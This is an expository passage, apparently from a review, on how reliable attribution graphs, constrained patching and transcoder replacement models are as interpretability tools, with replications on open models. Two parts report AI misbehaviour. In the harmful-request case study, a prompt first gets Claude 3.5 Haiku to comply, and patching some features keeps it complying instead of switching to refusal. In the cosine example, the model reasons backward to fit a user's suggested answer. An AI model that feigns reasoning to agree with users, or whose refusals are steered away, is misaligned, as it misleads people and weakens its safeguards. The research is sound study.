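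This failure can be reconciled with the graph, because the "known answer" features were still active and could have suppressed the "can't answer" features. But a refusal would also have counted as confirmation, since a graph that shows excitation and inhibition without reliable magnitudes is compatible with either outcome. Lindsey and colleagues conclude more modestly that they found only some of the features and connections involved, based on this failure and the high strengths their other patches needed.

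The most troubling result is that the same change to a model's features had different effects depending on whether attention patterns were frozen. In one case study, a prompt got the model to start complying with a harmful request, but the model switched to refusing when it began its next sentence. The graph showed "new sentence" features promoting "However", the word that opened the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero with attention patterns frozen, the model mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly, but when attention was free to change, it went on complying.

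The frozen experiment confirmed the edge in the graph, but anyone who ran only that experiment would have concluded that the features affect only the wording of the refusal. In normal operation, the refusal itself depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the key mechanism works through attention and is missing from their graphs. A second patch on the same prompt supports this inference. Activating a feature for the harmful request at an earlier token could make the model refuse at once, but only when attention was not frozen. A constrained patch can therefore confirm an edge in the graph and still be misleading about what the model would do without those features.

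### Why the steering factors are so large

Most of these experiments used negative factors, although setting a feature to zero seems like the natural way to find out what it does. Ameisen and colleagues also often injected new features at well above their typical activation. They call the choice of factor "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

Their explanation is that the patches capture a mechanism incompletely, even when the features play the role shown in the graph. This fits the limited patching range, which usually leaves out some of what a feature writes, and their view that many features are only partial contributors to a larger component.

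Suppose, for example, that the "Texas" features carry a third of the signal that the state is Texas, and other features and the reconstruction error carry the rest in the same direction. Setting the "Texas" features to 0 leaves two thirds of the signal. Multiplying them by −2 subtracts three times their original contribution, which removes the whole signal.

The explanation is harder to accept for the larger factors. A factor of −10, as used in the poems, subtracts eleven times the original contribution. Either the chosen features carry less than a tenth of the signal and the graph omits most of the mechanism, or the patch overshoots and puts the model in a state far from any it normally reaches.

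A result can still be informative when the patch overshoots, because a strong push in an arbitrary direction shouldn't produce the right capital or a synonym in the right language. The harmful-request case also gives some direct evidence that strength alone isn't enough. The feature that could trigger an immediate refusal had to be set to 10 times its later activation. Lindsey and colleagues then tried more general features for the same topic over a range of strengths, and the probability of refusal never rose above 6%. But they ran comparisons like this for only a few cases, and patching random features at the same strength would have been a useful baseline in every case.

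### How far the cases can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, which they describe as existence proofs and a biased sample, so the cases can't show how often a graph is right. This bias is less damaging than it might be because the researchers tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the cases. They mostly selected prompts for readable graphs rather than successful patches.

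The tests are also coarse. An attribution graph gives a number for every edge, but researchers usually patch whole supernodes and check whether other supernodes and outputs go up or down. A graph with every edge twice as strong would pass most of the same tests. The tests can also miss errors within a supernode if a few of its features account for the whole effect.

The choice of layers also makes the test easier to pass. In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues reported results for the patching range that suppressed the logit most for each supernode. This inflates the size of the effect and favors the expected direction, since a supernode would appear to fail only if it failed at every range. The choice has less influence on the pattern across other supernodes, such as "say DA_" responding to both "Digital" and "Analytics", because the researchers didn't select the range for that pattern.

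Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and supernodes before they measured the results of the patches. This prevented them from moving a feature out of "Texas" or renaming it if patching it didn't have the expected effect. It doesn't constrain the steering factor or the patching range, so the most convincing results are those in which the graph predicts a specific new output, as in the Sacramento swap.

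Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of a large number, which it can't compute directly, by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get a supposed cosine of 0.8. Inhibiting the features along this path moved the response away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also ran a check that didn't require a patching factor or layer range: they changed the hint in the prompt. The model's written reasoning consistently arrived at whatever answer the user suggested. When they changed the hint for a square root that the model could compute, it reached the correct answer every time.

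## Systematic measurements and later work by others

In the case studies, researchers patched groups of features they had assembled by hand. Ameisen and colleagues also ran three broader tests. In two, they ablated (set to zero) every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. In the third, they compared how the replacement model and the underlying model respond to the same disturbance.

### Influence and ablation

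The two ablation tests rely on a score called influence, which estimates how much one node matters to another over all the paths between them. To compute it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total going into the same node, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence matrix is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

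where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. The layer-4 feature in the earlier example had incoming edges of 2.0, −0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their absolute values add up to 3.0, so the layer-2 feature supplies a share of 0.67. If the layer-4 feature in turn supplies 0.3 of the input to a logit, this path gives the layer-2 feature an influence of 0.2 on that logit. Since the signs are gone, influence can't distinguish excitation from inhibition.

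In the first test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature by constrained patching over several ranges. They measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Of three predictors they compared, the feature's influence on the output correlated best with the measured change, followed by the weight of its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

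The most useful part of this result is that influence predicts better than direct edge weight. A feature's direct effect on the logits largely follows from the arithmetic of the patch. Influence also counts multi-step paths, so its advantage suggests that some of those paths exist in the underlying model. However, influence is also normalized at every node, unlike direct edge weight, and this may account for part of the advantage.

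In the second test, they measured the effect of each ablation on later features. The patching range was [i, i+2], where i is the layer of the ablated feature, and they recorded the absolute change in each later feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation between this change and the graph's influence score was 0.72, averaged over the 20 prompts. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, so features with more influence on a target usually had a larger effect on it when ablated. Few pairs combined a high influence with no effect, or a low influence with a large one.

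The method guarantees part of this agreement. With a range that ends at layer i+2, the direct effect on targets in layers i+1 to i+3 must match the edge weight, apart from changes in normalization. In the earlier example, removing the layer-2 feature switches the target off, a change of 100%, while removing the layer-3 feature raises it from 1.8 to 2.4, a change of 33%. The two features' shares of the input are 67% and 20%, so the ranking is correct, as it would be for any transcoder.

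The 18-layer model has 17 layers with MLPs. If features were spread evenly over them, about a third of all source-target pairs would be close enough for this guarantee. Even for those pairs, the correlation may not be perfect, because influence includes indirect paths that the clamp blocks. Frozen attention may also raise the correlation. If no head attends to a token, a feature on that token has no influence on other positions in the graph and no effect on them in the experiment, regardless of how good the transcoder is.

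Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of range arbitrary. The 0.72 is an average over both near and far targets, so a separate figure for targets beyond layer i+3 would be a better test of knock-on effects.

### Comparing whole internal states

The third test measures mechanistic faithfulness more generally. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the underlying model and the local replacement model at one token position, froze attention patterns in both, and compared the two models' internal states at every later layer. The replacement model could activate previously inactive features, as in iterative patching. This test is not constrained patching, in which researchers change only the underlying model and compare the result with a graph.

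They used three kinds of disturbance: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, and changing an earlier feature. They consider the third the most realistic, because random directions may have little effect on the model and encoder vectors are the directions the replacement model is most sensitive to.

For each model, they subtracted the undisturbed state from the disturbed one to get the net change, then compared the two models' changes using cosine similarity and normalized squared error. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the changes and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Normalized squared error also accounts for their sizes. It is 0 for a perfect match and would be 1 for a model whose state didn't change at all.

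One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 would also have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement model's reaction at this layer is probably about the right size but points in a somewhat different direction. Across other starting layers and kinds of disturbance, the similarity after one layer was between 0.6 and 0.8.

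The errors then compound. The direction gets gradually worse, while the size can become very inaccurate. If the replacement model's change grows to three times the correct length, the error is 5.2 even if the cosine is still 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. The underlying model divides the residual stream by its current size, which dampens disturbances that enlarge the stream, and the local replacement model lacks this damping.

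Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activations more accurately than smaller ones, but their directions were slightly less faithful and their errors in size were worse. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a replacement model will respond to changes as the underlying model does.

### Why the case studies could still succeed

These results seem hard to reconcile with the Sacramento swap and the other successful patches. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, predicting the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later.

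The two can coexist partly because the third test counts every direction in the residual stream equally, whereas a case study depends on a few of them. Suppose a disturbance moves both models by 1 in the direction that promotes "Sacramento". It also moves each model by 2 in a different direction that doesn't affect the answer, and these two other directions are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between the changes is only 0.2, even though both models move equally towards "Sacramento". The overall similarity could also be high while the models disagree in the one direction that matters.

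The clamp also leaves fewer layers in which errors can build up. If a patch covers layers 1 to 12 of the 18-layer model, the graph only has to predict correctly how the last few MLPs respond. The supernode tests are coarse enough that a graph can pass them even if its magnitudes are badly wrong.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues found broadly similar cosine similarities for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and per-layer transcoders, although CLTs might be expected to be less faithful because they can merge several steps of the model's computation into one feature. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the intervention, but in the largest ones errors built up slightly faster over several layers. The researchers suggest that CLTs may benefit from having shorter paths, with fewer steps where errors can occur.

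CLTs have a clearer advantage in how much of a graph they explain. One measure is the replacement score, the fraction of the influence from input to output that runs entirely through features rather than error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. The score does not measure whether the underlying model uses the same steps.

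The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training systematically pushes CLTs to get the steps wrong. Training penalizes active features, so using one early feature that writes to several layers incurs a smaller penalty than adding a separate feature for an intermediate step. The post describes a two-step circuit that a one-layer CLT reconstructs perfectly on every input, even though the CLT leaves out the second step.

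Constrained patching can miss this kind of error. In the earlier toy model, feature A hid the step from MLP 1 to MLP 2, yet clamping both layers still gave the correct final result. Ending the range at layer 1 would reveal the step, because MLP 2's output would then fall even though it wasn't patched. Researchers who keep only the range with the largest effect could miss this evidence.

### Reproductions on open models

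The *circuit-tracer* library lets researchers outside Anthropic run these experiments on open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users specify an intervention by giving a feature's layer, token position, index and new value. They have to request constrained patching explicitly.

Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to 10 times their activation on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. The swap works on this second, much smaller model, but it needed higher factors than on Claude 3.5 Haiku and left the output much less certain. The evidence is only partly independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen coauthored the library paper.

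Hanna and colleagues' second demonstration used ordinary steering over a whole generated passage. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the features for Spanish text to −2 times their value at nearly every position during generation, Gemma continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This shows that the features affect the output language, but it doesn't isolate a particular path in the graph.

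In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied how GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a year later than 11. Part of the mechanism was already known, since earlier work had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which 79 were active on an average token. The replacement model matched the next token 59% of the time.

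The researchers made an attribution graph for this one prompt and collected the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the top 10 outputs. They then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature directly promoted every possible answer. Some features promoted larger numbers, as expected, but several of the most influential ones depended little on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third promoted even numbers after odd ones. One influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

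Goodfire carried out no interventions, so it replicated the graph-building method without testing the graph. The direct-effect calculation multiplies a feature's decoder vectors by the vectors for the output tokens, which leaves out the feature's effects through later features. Goodfire suggests that this omission could explain why some features' direct effects didn't match the texts that activated them. Constrained patching could check this by inhibiting the feature that promotes 62 in prompts with the starting years 1711 and 1790. The effects should differ if the feature depends on later features to take account of the starting year.

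### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen tested their graphs with ordinary feature steering rather than constrained patching, using per-layer transcoders. They changed a feature's activation, multiplied the difference by the feature's decoder vector, and added the result to the MLP output as the model ran. Each feature writes to only one layer, so there are no later writes to count twice and no need for a patching range.

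Their main task used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as one for "accountant". The model had to choose "a" or "an" before naming what was described. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

The researchers used a fixed rule to find features for the planned word. Each feature had to be active at the last token of the prompt and either promote the planned word or have that word in at least 5 of its 10 most activating texts. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an", and multiplying them by 5 corrected many of the models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models produce by default.

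Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the interventions on random features, a control that most of the Anthropic case studies lacked. Removing random features sometimes hurt performance, but amplifying them did not improve it. The improvement with the planned-word features therefore can't be explained by a strong push in an arbitrary direction.

They then tested rhyming couplets, using 985 opening lines. They multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and injected those from another couplet at 7 times their activation. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

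The researchers then tested whether the models also wrote the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the models complete both while steering towards the new rhyme. The models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme for both lines. The features influenced the final word, but there was little sign that the models had prepared for it. If the researchers had measured only the final word, they could have mistaken this for the kind of planning reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

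### Tracing attention

Another line of work deals with the attention patterns that constrained patching freezes. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described how to explain why a head attends to a particular token. Before normalization, a head's attention score comes from multiplying the residual stream at the token that is attending (the query) by a matrix and then by the residual stream at the token it might attend to (the key). If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

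score = Σ a_i · b_j · (v_iᵀ W v_j) + bias and error terms

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of a query feature and a key feature, v_i and v_j are their directions, and W is the head's matrix. The largest terms correspond to the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the head's attention score.

Connecting these scores to an attribution graph also requires knowing which heads carry each edge. This is impractical with transcoders, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues considered adding interpretable units for the attention layers, either transcoders that replace those layers or sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on their outputs. An SAE breaks activations into features, like a transcoder, but reconstructs the same activations it reads. Both options accumulated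 so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

They instead trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighboring layers. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the original prompt. Even a direct edge in such a graph can fail an intervention test.

Kamath and colleagues used interventions that were almost the opposite of constrained patching. They changed a feature only where selected heads use it to decide where to attend, and let the attention patterns respond. In the Aunt Sally example, they reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" in this way for roughly 3–10% of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They think that other heads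 normally compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves. Freezing attention can therefore also make a patch look more powerful than it would be in normal operation.

The method also explained two cases that the earlier graphs had left unexplained. In the question about the end of World War II, the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, and the results of changing these features supported that account. In the French antonym prompt, inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

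### Testing edges one at a time

The largest test of individual edges uses a different kind of graph, in which each node covers one turn of a conversation. This keeps the graphs manageable for long conversations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, studied conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at four layers, and for some of the SAEs they averaged the residual stream over each turn.

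For each graph, they took the 40 strongest edges between layers. They added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature's preactivation. Across 300 conversations and three types of SAE, they made 36,000 interventions. The target's preactivation changed in the predicted direction in almost 100% of interventions overall and in at least 95% for every graph. Effect sizes also correlated with edge weights, though less closely in longer conversations and for the turn-averaged features.

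This test checks individual edges, which the supernode experiments rarely do, but it is easier to pass than Ameisen and colleagues' test of knock-on effects. Der and colleagues calculate an edge weight from a gradient, the slope of the target's response to a very small change in the source. If the added vector is small enough, the slope should usually predict the direction of the target's response correctly. Removing or reversing a feature, as in the case studies, is often a much larger change. Der and colleagues also tested only the strongest edges, and one of their graphs, for a 14-turn conversation, had 10.4 million edges before pruning.
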